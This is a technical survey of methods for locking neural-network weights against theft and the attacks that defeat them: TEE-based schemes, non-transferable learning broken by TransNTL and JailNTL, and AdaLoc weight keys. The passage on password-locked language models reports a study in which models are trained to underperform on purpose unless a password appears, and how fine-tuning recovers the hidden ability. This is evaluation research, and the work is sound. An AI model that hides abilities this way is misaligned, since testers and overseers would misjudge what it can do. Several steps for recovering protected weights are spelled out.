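The method alters only weights extremely close to one constant, c, near the middle of the distribution. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, c is −0.0012, and the altered weights differ from it by at most 0.00008. The TEE can therefore store a single value for all the altered weights, plus their positions. A controller trained by trial and error picks the filters where errors do the most damage. An optimisation program then gives the chosen weights harmful new values within the range of the network's ordinary weights, so that they do not stand out.

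Changing 275 of the ResNet-18's 11.17 million weights, about 0.002%, cut its accuracy from 93.07% to 10%, the same as guessing. Applying the same optimisation to 275 randomly chosen weights left accuracy at 91.35%. Restoring the secrets returned accuracy to 93.07%.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues then attacked their own lock as a thief with the files would. Trimming unusually large weights back towards the middle never brought accuracy above 50%. They also fine-tuned a locked VGG-11, another image classifier, on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, which raised its accuracy from 10.78% to 48.75%, compared with 92.39% for the original. Like MaungMaung and Kiya, they don't report the accuracy of a new network trained on the same pictures.

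A thief who knows the design has better options, because every altered weight was originally close to c, which is practically zero. Only the positions of the altered weights are secret, and these weights are likely to be among the larger ones in their filters. The thief could set suspicious weights to zero, a few at a time, and check whether accuracy improves on some labelled pictures.

A thief who has the device may not have to guess. The GPU computes each layer with the wrong weights, the TEE corrects the affected channels, and the next layer runs outside the TEE. If the corrected numbers pass through ordinary memory, as this arrangement suggests, the thief can compare them with the GPU's results. For example, if one altered weight receives the input 2 and the correction is −1, the published weight is 0.5 too high. With several altered weights in one filter, the thief needs several inputs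 and must solve a small set of equations. Zhou, Luo and colleagues considered only thieves who copy a model out of an app and run it elsewhere. A later attack, Collapse, broke the transformation.

### Disguising every filter

ShadowNet, by Zhang and colleagues, changes all the weights of the linear layers before they reach the GPU. For a layer with 100 filters, the owner draws 20 random masks of the same shape, adds one of them to each filter, and appends the 20 masks. The GPU gets these 120 arrays in a secret order, runs the input through all of them, and returns the results. Each masked filter gives the true result plus its mask's result, so the TEE subtracts the mask's result to recover the true one. The TEE also masks the inputs.

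The weakness is that filters share masks. For example, the mask (7, −5) turns the filters (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1) into (7.1, −5.2) and (7.3, −4.9). The thief does not know which arrays share a mask, but can subtract every pair. If two arrays have different masks, the difference is large random numbers. If they share one, the mask cancels and leaves small numbers that look like weights, here (−0.2, −0.3). Subtracting the mask itself from the first array gives exactly (0.1, −0.2).

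That recovers the filters but not their order. To recover the order, Zhang and colleagues assigned each filter to the position of the most similar filter in the same layer of the related public model. This put more than 95% of the filters in the right place. ArrowMatch is a matching attack on TransLinkGuard, a later lock for language models that keeps a secret order in the TEE.

### Keeping the strongest components

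*SLIP* (2024) splits each table of weights using singular value decomposition, a standard method from linear algebra that rewrites a table as a sum of simpler ones, its singular components. Each component consists of one column of numbers, one row of numbers and a strength. In language models the strengths fall off quickly, so a few components account for much of the table's effect.

SLIP keeps the most sensitive components on a secure side, which can be a TEE or the owner's server, and sends the rest to the device. A table of 3,072 by 3,072 weights has about 9.4 million entries, while one component takes 6,145 numbers, so keeping 30 components on the secure side would mean storing about 2% as many numbers as the full table. The secure side adds noise to what it sends out and cancels it exactly afterwards, so accuracy doesn't change. The delay depends mainly on the connection between the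 two sides.

SLIP's developers call it the first such method that is both practical and provably secure. But a proof that noise hides the messages between the two sides doesn't by itself show that the exposed components are useless to a thief. A thief who knows of a public model related to the stolen one could take the missing components from it and repair the differences by fine-tuning. A company that trained its model from scratch and never published a version of it would be better protected against this attack. It is also unsettled how many components to hold back for a given level of security, and SLIP's developers leave a method for finding the best split to future work.

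### What a public relative gives the thief

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, were the first to test these locks systematically. They reviewed 15 designs and excluded five. Three of those, including Slalom, don't protect weights, one needs two TEEs that check each other, and one loses too much accuracy. They grouped the other ten into five types and, with settings that followed the original papers, attacked one design of each type: DarkneTZ, Serdab, Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet.

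Their attacker is a thief with the device. The model returns only a label for each picture, without a confidence score, which is also how all 24 popular Android apps they surveyed behave. The thief may ask about fewer pictures than 1% of the training set and proceeds as follows:

1. The thief works out the network's architecture from the exposed part and the outputs, and downloads a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture.
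2. The thief copies the exposed weights into that model. In the places where the TEE hides something, the public weights remain. For ShadowNet, the thief first removes the masks and restores the order.
3. The thief sends pictures to the locked model, collects the labels, and fine-tunes the copy on them.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attack on three classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG16) with four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and the face collection UTKFace). Their white-box baseline is the plain model without fine-tuning, and their black-box baseline is the public model fine-tuned on the labels. The ratios below are averages over all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The last column counts the combinations in which the thief's copy came within five percentage points of the plain model, the margin the Tsinghua researchers later used to define a successful theft.

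| What the TEE keeps | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy relative to black-box | Within five points, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 95.91% | 4.28× | 12 |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 87.55% | 3.92× | 5 |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 93.94% | 4.03× | 7 |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.92% | 3.91× | 4 |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 92.61% | 3.76× | 4 |
| ReLU functions, masks and order (ShadowNet) | 91.58% | 4.28× | 10 |
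| Everything (black-box) | 19.88% | 1.00× | 0 |

The ratios probably exaggerate the failure. The black-box baseline looks weak, because a thief who starts from a good public classifier and several hundred labelled pictures should score more than 20% on CIFAR-10. A stronger baseline would shrink every ratio in the table. The distance from the plain model does not depend on that baseline, and it is small for most designs. ShadowNet disguises the most weights but did worst, because the thief could undo the disguise.

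Some locks held in particular cases. The stolen AlexNet for STL-10 reached 35.98% against ShadowNet and 37.60% against SOTER, while the plain model scored 76.55%. In a further test on ResNet-34, a deeper classifier, Magnitude kept the thief at 14.31% on CIFAR-10, close to the black-box result of 12.07%. But on CIFAR-100, Magnitude let the thief's ResNet-34 reach 74.68%, compared with 80.85% for the plain model.

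Zhang and colleagues also ran membership inference on the stolen copies. When the last layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 was in the TEE, as in DarkneTZ, the attack was right 81.10% of the time. Mo and colleagues had found that hiding this layer made such attacks no better than guessing, but their attacker worked without the hidden layer, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker first trained a replacement for it.

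### How much has to stay inside

An owner could respond by moving more of the network into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues increased the protected part step by step until stealing the model was no easier than in the black-box baseline. For locks that keep the last layers, this share of the network's arithmetic had to run inside:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
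| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

On average, 82% of the arithmetic has to run in the TEE. The share was 95% for the first layers, 91% for the largest weights and 95% for randomly chosen layers. Because the TEE computes about 30 times as slowly as a GPU, splitting the network saves less than a fifth of the time. The share also depends on the task. AlexNet needed 39% for one task and 100% for another, and Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict the figure for a new model without running the attacks.

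Protecting the training data required much less computation inside the chip. Running the last layers there, on average 17% of the arithmetic, was enough to make membership inference no better than guessing. DarkneTZ's approach is therefore reasonable for its original purpose of protecting training data, although shielding one layer is not always enough.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness of these designs on the order of the steps. In all of them, the owner trains the whole network on private data and then chooses a part to hide. Training changes weights throughout the network, so every exposed layer contains information that a thief could not have downloaded from a public source.

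### Training the secret separately

Their own lock, TEESlice, separates the private part of the model before training instead of after. The owner takes a public model as a backbone, keeps its weights fixed, and adds small layers called slices, each of which takes the output of one backbone layer and passes its result to a later one. Only the slices learn from the private data. On the device, the GPU runs the backbone's multiplications, and the TEE runs the slices and the simple functions. A thief who copies the files therefore gets only the public model, which was already free to download.

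Eighteen slices together are about as large as one backbone layer, but a network with all possible slices would still be too much for the TEE to handle. The owner therefore gives each slice an adjustable importance factor and trains the slices and factors together. The program then repeatedly removes a few of the least important slices and retrains the rest, continuing only while accuracy stays above 99% of a conventionally trained model's. The procedure takes about as long as training the original model.

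An earlier design, eNNclave, also used an unchanged public network but kept only the last layer private. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lost 34% of its accuracy on average. Slices throughout the network let the private data affect every stage of the computation.

TEESlice masks the numbers passing between the TEE and the GPU, which would otherwise reveal what the slices compute. It does this as Slalom does, and can check the GPU's results in the same way. Against TEESlice, the thief's copies averaged 1.23 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 3.76 to 4.28 times for the other locks, and none came near the original. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker up to 30,000 labelled pictures and found no statistically significant difference between TEESlice and the black-box baseline. Like the Tsinghua researchers, they leave out attacks on the TEE itself.

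TEESlice kept an average of 4.95% of the arithmetic in the TEE, ranging from 0.3% for VGG16 to 12.5% for AlexNet. On a desktop with SGX, it classified 41 to 86 pictures per second, on average 18 times as many as with the whole model in the TEE. VGG16 raised that average with gains of 27 to 47 times, compared with 6 to 13 times for the two smaller classifiers. The GPU alone classified 103 to 495 pictures per second, so the protection still slowed classification considerably. The slices took 40% of the time, moving data between the TEE and GPU took 36%, and the simple functions took 21%.

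Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained from the larger backbone. ResNet-18 had one larger loss on CIFAR-100, where it dropped from 79.94% to 76.79%, well beyond the 1% that the pruning procedure is meant to allow. VGG16 lost a fraction of a point on STL-10 and gained slightly on the other three datasets.

TEESlice suits a model that an owner would otherwise fine-tune from a public one, such as a classifier for a company's own products or a hospital's scans. The owner has to train it this way from the start, because the private knowledge in a finished model can't be separated out. TEESlice does not suit a company whose secret is the large pretrained model itself, because the valuable weights would have to go in the backbone on the GPU, where a thief can read them.

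The evidence for language models is thinner. Zhang and colleagues tested BART, a language model from 2019, on three sets of short texts. The thief averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, 56.05% in the black-box baseline and 81.46% with the plain model. Their argument for today's large models relies on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small added tables, which can be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model. Those tables could serve as slices, but Zhang and colleagues did not build such a system. It would need fresh masks for every layer and every new fragment of text. The paper's reviewers already worried that a device in heavy use might run out of masks. The proposed remedy is for the device to fetch a new batch from the model's owner when fewer than 5% remain.

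## 2021 to 2025: models trained to fail outside approved data

A customer with the right key or chip can run a locked model on any data. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) proposed limiting the data a model works on rather than who can use it. They trained image classifiers to be accurate on one approved collection of pictures and wrong on all others. They suggest that a company could use this method to prevent a recommendation system trained on data from adults from being used on teenagers.

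The basic version of this lock has no secret. Anyone who copies the files gets a model that works on the approved data, so the lock doesn't stop a thief who wants the model for its original purpose. It helps an owner who sells a model for one market or one type of image and doesn't want it used elsewhere. Adding a secret mark to the approved inputs turns it into a key lock.

Researchers call the approved data the source domain and the other data the target domain. The two usually share the same labels but look different, like handwritten digits and house numbers.

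### Rewarding wrong answers

Training normally reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. Wang and colleagues subtract a term that grows with the errors on unapproved pictures, so training also pushes those errors up:

L = L_S − min(β, α × L_T × D)

D = min(β′, α′ × MMD)

L_S is the average error on approved pictures, and L_T is the average error on unapproved ones. The error on one picture is in effect the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The error is 0.01 at a probability of 99%, 4.6 at 1%, and 9.2 at 0.01%. The scaling factors α and α′ are both 0.1, and the caps β and β′ are both 1.

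D depends on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart the network keeps the two kinds of picture. The early layers turn each picture into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last few layers pick a label from it. For two representations at distance d, the program computes e^(−d²), which is 1 if they coincide and close to 0 if they are far apart. Then

MMD = average over pairs of approved pictures + average over pairs of unapproved pictures − 2 × average over mixed pairs.

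Suppose a representation is just one number. If every picture has the value 0, the MMD is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If the approved pictures stay at 0 and the unapproved ones all move to 1, the MMD is 2 − 2e^(−1), or about 1.26. If the unapproved ones move to 2 instead, it is about 1.96.

Wang and colleagues added the MMD because rewarding errors alone might change only the last layers. The early layers would still represent a cat in an unapproved picture much like a cat in an approved one, and a thief could repair the last layers with a few labelled examples. Because D multiplies L_T, the model gets no reward for errors on unapproved pictures when the two sets of representations match. With L_T = 4, the reward is 0 when the MMD is 0, and about 0.08 when the MMD is 1.96.

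The caps keep the subtracted term from dominating L. A network can always make its errors worse by giving the correct label an even smaller probability, so without a cap, training could keep lowering L this way while accuracy on approved pictures decayed. Once the subtracted term reaches 1, worse errors no longer lower L, and training can lower it only by reducing L_S. The cap on D similarly limits how much training can lower L by increasing the distance between representations.

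In one test, the approved data was MNIST-M, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. An ordinary classifier trained on it scored 97.0% on MNIST, the same kind of digits on a plain background. The locked classifier scored 11.7% on MNIST, about as good as guessing, while accuracy on MNIST-M fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

Owners often cannot list all the data on which a model should fail. For this case, Wang and colleagues train a generator to imitate the approved pictures, push the imitations away from the originals in four directions and to five distances, and train the network to fail on them. This worked almost as well as training on known unapproved data, with some gaps. A classifier locked to SYN-D, a set of artificial digits, still classified 39.2% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 60.4% without the lock.

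### A patch as the key

Wang and colleagues make a key by approving only pictures that carry a secret patch, which is a faint tint over the whole picture. They add a fixed amount v to the red value of every pixel whose row or column number is even, which is three quarters of the pixels. They set v to 20 for simple digits, 80 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for VisDA, a collection that pairs computer-rendered objects with real photographs. During training, the patched pictures are the approved data. The unapproved data is the same pictures without the patch, plus generated imitations with and without it.

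The locked CIFAR-10 classifier scored 85.9% on patched pictures and 11.5% on the same pictures without the patch. For the rendered objects in VisDA, the scores were 93.2% with the patch and 20.9% without it. The patch also partly unlocked the CIFAR-10 classifier for other data. The classifier scored 42.3% on patched pictures from STL-10, another set of photographs with ten labels.

This patch is a much weaker key than the 48-bit block transforms of MaungMaung and Kiya. A thief who knows the pattern only has to guess v, which has at most 255 possible values, and can check each guess on a few labelled pictures. Wang and colleagues left forgery to future work. A random pattern would be harder to guess, but a thief with the files could still treat its values as unknowns and train them on labelled pictures, much as attackers did with the hidden scales of passport layers.

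### What later versions change

Later designs mostly keep the plan but change which data the network has to get wrong. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) surveys them. CUTI-domain (2023) drops the MMD term and trains the network to fail on both the original unapproved pictures and hybrids, which a style-transfer program makes by giving unapproved pictures the look of approved ones. CUPI-domain (2024) uses the same error term. When the owner doesn't know the unapproved data, both methods generate substitutes with random styles.

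H-NTL (2024) separates the content of a picture, meaning the object it shows, from its style, such as colour and texture. The network learns to answer from the content of approved pictures and from the style of unapproved ones. Style has little to do with which object is shown, so the answers on unapproved data are mostly wrong. This also gives the network a definite answer to imitate, so training doesn't have to push an error up without limit. DSO (2023) similarly teaches the network a wrong label for unapproved data, for instance the correct label's number plus one. If the network learned this exactly, a thief who noticed the pattern could subtract one to get the right answer.

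Few of these designs were tested against serious attacks. According to *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024), earlier studies mostly ran the locked model on unapproved data and ignored what happens after fine-tuning. Of the 11 works on such locks that the survey covers, four tested fine-tuning on approved data, three on unapproved data, and four tested neither.

### Fine-tuning on approved pictures

Wang and colleagues tried to break their own lock with six methods for removing watermarks. They tested a version meant for proving ownership, in which the patch makes the classifier fail instead of making it work. Four of the methods fine-tuned the network for 200 passes over 30% of its training pictures. One added a new watermark, and one deleted 70% of the weights. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on patched pictures was 14.8% before the attacks and between 12.9% and 15.0% afterwards.

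Ordinary fine-tuning probably achieved so little because the classifier already got the approved pictures right. Its errors were small, so each step hardly changed the weights, and the pictures contained no information about how the network should behave on other data.

Hong, Shen and Liu (2024), in *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile*, found that adding a little random noise to approved pictures made locked classifiers treat them like unapproved data. An ordinary classifier becomes less confident about unfamiliar pictures, but the locked ones became more confident and tended to give them all the same label. This is a problem for legitimate customers, whose cameras also add noise.

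Hong and colleagues explain this by how firmly the network has learned each behaviour. Small changes to the weights quickly spoil its accuracy on approved pictures but hardly affect its failure on unapproved ones. Failure is the more robust of the two, so it spreads to everything the network hasn't seen. For a thief, this means that noisy approved pictures can stand in for unapproved data. Their attack, TransNTL, uses them as follows:

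1. The thief takes some labelled approved pictures and makes several altered versions, with two types of noise and with blur.
2. The program finds the alteration that changes the network's answers most, compared with its answers for the clean pictures.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the network still labels the clean pictures correctly and gives the same answers for the altered ones.
4. It calculates each adjustment at a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is especially high. This favours solutions that small changes to the weights don't spoil, which makes the correct behaviour the robust one.

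The attack never uses unapproved pictures. Hong and colleagues gave it 10% of the approved data, which would be about 800 pictures if each training set had 8,000 as in Wang and colleagues' experiments. These were the accuracies on unapproved data:

| Approved → unapproved data | No lock | Original lock | After TransNTL | CUTI lock | After TransNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 68.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 9.9% | 62.3% |
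| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.4% | 11.1% | 60.3% | 10.2% | 65.2% |
| VisDA, rendered → photographs | 34.0% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| MNIST → other digits | 47.5% | 12.2% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 48.4% |
| House numbers → other digits | 54.7% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 10.9% | 55.3% |

The attack cost between 0.3 and 4.6 points of accuracy on approved data. CUTI, the newer lock, resisted it less well than the original lock in every test, and three of CUTI's five classifiers ended up slightly better on unapproved data than a classifier that was never locked. Fine-tuning on the clean pictures alone left both locks on CIFAR-10 intact. Most of the attack's effect came from requiring the same answers for altered pictures, which raised accuracy on STL-10 to 44.8% for the original lock and 59.3% for CUTI.

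The ownership version was also less robust than Wang and colleagues' six tests suggested. FT-SAM, an existing method for removing hidden triggers, used 10% of the data to raise a CUTI-trained model's accuracy on patched VisDA pictures from 17.6% to 83.2%. TransNTL raised it to 89.3%.

Results on the key version were more mixed. In the CIFAR-10 test, TransNTL raised accuracy on unapproved data from 30.4% to 42.0% for the original lock and from 37.2% to 63.4% for CUTI, compared with 71.9% for an unlocked classifier. In the VisDA test, it raised accuracy from 17.1% to 45.8% and from 20.0% to 47.8%, respectively, compared with 55.1% without a lock. But the attacker had approved pictures, which in this version carry the patch. Someone with several hundred of these could work out such a simple patch and would hardly need to attack the weights, so the test is weak evidence about a thief who has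 only unpatched pictures.

Hong and colleagues also proposed a repair. The owner adds step 3 of the attack to the original training, so the network gives consistent answers on altered pictures from the start. With this change, TransNTL did not raise the STL-10 accuracy of the CIFAR-10 classifier protected with CUTI, which stayed at 10.0%. On VisDA, the attack still raised accuracy from 7.0% to 23.6%. The defence and the attack use the same collection of alterations, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adapts by choosing different ones.

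### Disguising the pictures

TransNTL changes the model's weights, so an owner might hope to stop it by keeping the model in a trusted chip or behind an online service. *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, JailNTL, that changes the input pictures instead of the model. It needs 1% of the approved data and unlabelled unapproved pictures, which the attacker already has.

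The attacker trains one network to redraw unapproved pictures in the style of approved ones, and a second to distinguish the redrawn pictures from genuine approved ones. The first network is trained to make the second misclassify its output. With only this training, the first network could turn a cat into a convincing approved picture of a ship. The attacker therefore trains a third network to reconstruct the original picture from the redrawn one, which forces the redrawn picture to preserve the object. The attacker also trains the same networks in the opposite direction, from approved pictures to unapproved ones.

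The attacker then uses the locked model's output scores to refine the disguise. The aim is for the model to be as confident about disguised pictures as about approved ones, and to spread its answers as evenly over the labels. Since the attacker can't see the weights, the program changes its inputs slightly, measures how the scores change and uses this to estimate the direction of improvement.

Xiang and colleagues compared JailNTL with TransNTL, giving each 1% of the approved data. The table shows accuracy on the unapproved data:

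| Approved → unapproved data | Lock | Before | TransNTL | JailNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | Original | 9.8% | 27.2% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | CUTI | 9.0% | 60.3% | 64.7% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | Original | 11.0% | 37.7% | 39.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | CUTI | 9.9% | 55.9% | 43.5% |
| VisDA, rendered → photographs | Original | 6.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% |
| VisDA, rendered → photographs | CUTI | 10.0% | 33.5% | 25.4% |

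JailNTL did better in four of the six cases. It also reduced accuracy on approved data less, by 0.8 to 4.4 points, compared with 5.8 to 18.1 for TransNTL. JailNTL did worst on VisDA, where the two kinds of picture differ most. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on STL-10 → CIFAR-10 to resolution, because disguising the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures requires inventing detail they don't have.

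The attack works because the lock depends on how the data looks, which is easy to change. JailNTL restored more accuracy under CUTI than under the original lock in all three pairs, even though CUTI should be harder to attack because its training includes unapproved pictures restyled to look approved. Training a model to fail on pictures restyled by one program therefore didn't protect it against pictures restyled by another.

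A trusted chip would offer little protection here. An attacker can train the basic disguise without querying the locked model. Many phone apps hide the model's scores and return only a label, which would block the refinement step, but on CIFAR-10 → STL-10 the disguise reached 59.6% against the original lock without that step and 61.4% with it.

### NTLBench

The survey by Hong and colleagues came with a benchmark, NTLBench, which tests the original lock, CUTI, CUPI, H-NTL and SOPHON under the same conditions. SOPHON is a lock against fine-tuning and belongs with the designs that make retraining harder. The benchmark uses nine groups of image datasets and 15 attacks. Five attacks fine-tune on approved data, four fine-tune on labelled unapproved data, and six use unlabelled unapproved data. Ziming Hong and Tongliang Liu of the University of Sydney worked on TransNTL, JailNTL, H-NTL and the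 benchmark, so one group produced most of this evidence.

Before any attack, the locks worked well on simple pictures and badly on varied ones. On DomainNet, a large collection that ranges from photographs to sketches, an unlocked classifier scored 45.6% on approved data, while the locked versions scored 33.3% (H-NTL), 14.0% (CUTI), 7.6% (original lock) and 0.8% (CUPI). The unlocked classifier scored only 9.9% on unapproved data, so a lock had little accuracy to remove there. The benchmark's overall score averages the accuracy on approved data with the error rate on unapproved data. The unlocked classifier gets 67.9 and the best of these four locks 65.6, so by this measure the owner would do better without a lock.

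The published attack results are for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using VGG-13, an image classifier with roughly ten million weights. Each attacker had 10% of the training set and made up to 50 passes over it. The table gives the highest accuracy each type of attack reached on unapproved data. An ordinary classifier scores 65.7%.

| Lock | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning, approved data | TransNTL | Fine-tuning, unapproved data | Unlabelled unapproved data |
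|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9% | 10.0% | 44.3% | 37.8% | 52.8% |
| CUTI | 10.7% | 10.9% | 61.0% | 15.9% | 63.8% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 42.1% |
| CUPI | 11.3% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 58.4% | 43.6% |

At least one attack on each lock restored more than half of the answers, and attacks brought CUTI and H-NTL within about two points of the unlocked classifier. No single attack was best against all four locks, so a thief would have to try several. That takes little compute at this size, because the benchmark runs on one consumer graphics card.

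The last column shows results for source-free adaptation methods, which adjust a finished model to new data without its original training set. They typically use the model's own guesses on unlabelled pictures as provisional labels, refine those labels and fine-tune the model on them. Wang and colleagues had predicted that such methods would be ineffective against their lock. Some were ineffective, but one called PLUE raised accuracy on unapproved data from 9.9% to 52.8% for the original lock and from 10.7% to 63.8% for CUTI.

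CUTI's apparent resistance to fine-tuning on labelled unapproved data is doubtful. After all its layers were retrained, the classifier scored between 9% and 16% on approved and unapproved pictures alike, so the training had destroyed the model instead of unlocking it. A thief who saw this would start again with smaller training steps. Retraining only the last layer left all four locked models scoring between 9.6% and 12.1%. Wang and colleagues introduced the MMD term to block this repair, but CUTI, CUPI and H-NTL block it without that term.

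The benchmark also lacks a black-box baseline, so the figures for labelled data don't show how much the thief gained from the locked weights. That gain is clearer with TransNTL, because its attacker has no unapproved pictures to train on.

### From image classifiers to language models

Hong and colleagues suggest using these locks to keep language models safe, treating harmless requests as approved data and harmful ones as unapproved data. Their benchmark uses only images.

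*Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) describes an early version for text. Its classifiers decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data from genres such as telephone conversations, government documents and fiction. An ordinary classifier trained on articles from the magazine Slate scored 73.8% on Slate and 80.1% on government text, so a lock has to suppress a lot of ability outside the approved genre. The owner can restore access to a locked genre with a secret prompt or a small set of added layers. The survey lists no fine-tuning attack in that paper. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) also includes tests on language models, but it locks the data instead, altering it so that only one chosen model can read it.

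The weakness that TransNTL exploits in image models comes from the training objective, which trains a model more strongly to fail outside the approved data than to succeed on it. A language model trained with the same objective could have the same weakness. A failed attack can also make a lock look more secure than it is. The original lock resisted four kinds of fine-tuning on 30% of the approved data, but a better-designed attack broke it with a third as much.

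These results reveal much less about how much computation a thief would need to unlock a language model. A thief can retrain a classifier with ten million weights in minutes or hours, but a language model may have thousands of times as many. The results also don't settle whether such a lock could be built for a language model at all. An image classifier with ten labels fails if it picks the wrong one, but a language model produces free text, so its owner would have to define failure for every possible request. The DomainNet results suggest that the damage to approved uses grows as the data becomes more varied, and a general-purpose language model has to handle far more varied data than DomainNet contains.

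Disguising unapproved inputs would probably be easier with text than with images. JailNTL has to train several networks to make a photograph look approved without losing the object in it. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a language model can reword the question by hand or use another model to do it.

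## 2024 to 2026: passwords and weight keys for language models

A locked language model can fail by answering like a much weaker one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do this unless the user's prompt contains a password.

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, but their questions may fail to bring out an ability the model has. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid abilities behind passwords to find out which test methods would uncover them. They were not trying to stop theft, but a tester who can retrain the model and doesn't know the password is in the same position as a thief with the files, so the results also show how well a password protects a stolen model.

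### Training a model to need a password

The method needs a strong model, a weak model and a set of problems. Each problem x goes into the training data in two forms:

- x → the weak model's answer to x
- password + x + password → the strong model's answer to x

The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Instead of it, 80% of the weak examples had a wrong password such as "Swordfish are the best fish." Without these wrong passwords, the model might have learned to treat any extra sentence as the password.

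For programming, the strong model was a coding model from DeepSeek with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-4. The weak one was Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. The locked model started from the same DeepSeek model as the strong one, so it could already program before it was locked.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 maths problems, 3,726 faulty programs whose mistake the model had to explain, and 15,439 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on academic subjects. They then attacked the locks with problems they had not used to lock the models.

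### Unlocking with a few good answers

The simplest attack is to fine-tune the locked model on problems with good answers and no password. For tasks with long answers, a single example, repeated many times, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model became better than Llama but stayed below its own level with the password, however many examples it saw. On the faulty programs, training on reference explanations left the locked model far below that level, but training on examples from the strong model itself closed the gap.

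The examples could also come from a narrower field than the lock covered. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned on 512 examples from one branch of maths, one level of difficulty or one group of MMLU subjects. In maths this unlocked the other areas completely. On MMLU the results varied by subject but were usually about as good as with examples from every subject. In a model locked on both programming and maths, examples from one also helped to unlock the other. Giving each area its own password made little difference to the attack and made the locks worse to begin with.

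One example cannot teach a model to program, but DeepSeek's model had already learned to program in its original training, and the locking left that ability in the weights. The locking added a rule about when to use the ability, roughly "answer badly unless the password is there". Fine-tuning on a good answer without the password can weaken that rule with far smaller changes than it would need to teach programming. Since the model applies much the same rule in every subject, weakening it in one subject weakens it in the others.

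Even bad examples sometimes weakened the lock. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly raised its accuracy.

All of these locks came from fine-tuning a finished model, which tends to change it only superficially. To check whether locking from the start works better, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models of 18 million weights to apply chains of simple functions to four digits. The locked models were trained to give weak answers that skipped half of the 32 functions. Models locked from the first step of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the number was still small.

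### Unlocking without good answers

A thief who cannot write good answers may still be able to recognise them, for instance by running a program to see whether it works. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts. In one version, expert iteration, the model writes 640 answers and the attacker fine-tunes it on the best 64, repeating the cycle 50 times.

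This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining faulty programs. It did much worse in maths, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves a maths problem, leaving few correct attempts to learn from. Models locked to produce random text gave the method almost nothing to learn from.

An owner could therefore defeat reinforcement learning by making the locked behaviour worse. That barely helps against a thief who can train the model on good answers, since models locked to random text needed only slightly more examples than the others. A thief who trains on a few examples of middling quality and then uses reinforcement learning can often get good results in fewer steps than with reinforcement learning alone.

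Good answers are easy to find for programming or school maths but scarce for abilities that exceed what people can demonstrate, and Greenblatt and colleagues consider fine-tuning unreliable when good answers are scarce. They also warn that their locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for some other reason, because they had just trained the strong behaviour into the locked models.

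Later designs for language models kept the key in the prompt. One trains the model to refuse every instruction that lacks the key, and another, SudoLM, locks only chosen areas of knowledge. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that these designs share the weakness of password-locked models, because an attacker who doesn't know the key can still fine-tune the model to show the locked behaviour.

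### Keys that restore missing weights

The alternative is to release weights that don't work as they stand. NNSplitter did this for image classifiers by altering a few hundred weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, describe a lock called AdaLoc that removes many more. Its key is a list of positions and values:

κ = {(i, vᵢ) for every i in S}

The owner locks the model by setting the protected weights to zero, and the user unlocks it by writing the true values back. AdaLoc protects the 5% of neurons or filters in each layer whose weights are largest in total.

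For example, a neuron might have the weights 0.2, 3, −0.1 and −2. The owner protects the two largest in magnitude, so the key lists their positions and values, {(2, 3), (4, −2)}, and the published weights are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3, 1), the true output is 0.2 + 6 − 0.3 − 2 = 3.9, while the locked neuron gives −0.1.

A thief with the files sees the zeros and knows which weights are missing. Call them a and b. Suppose the thief also has two inputs with their correct outputs:

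1. For (1, 2, 3, 1), the correct output is 3.9 and the locked one is −0.1. The missing part is 4, so 2a + b = 4.
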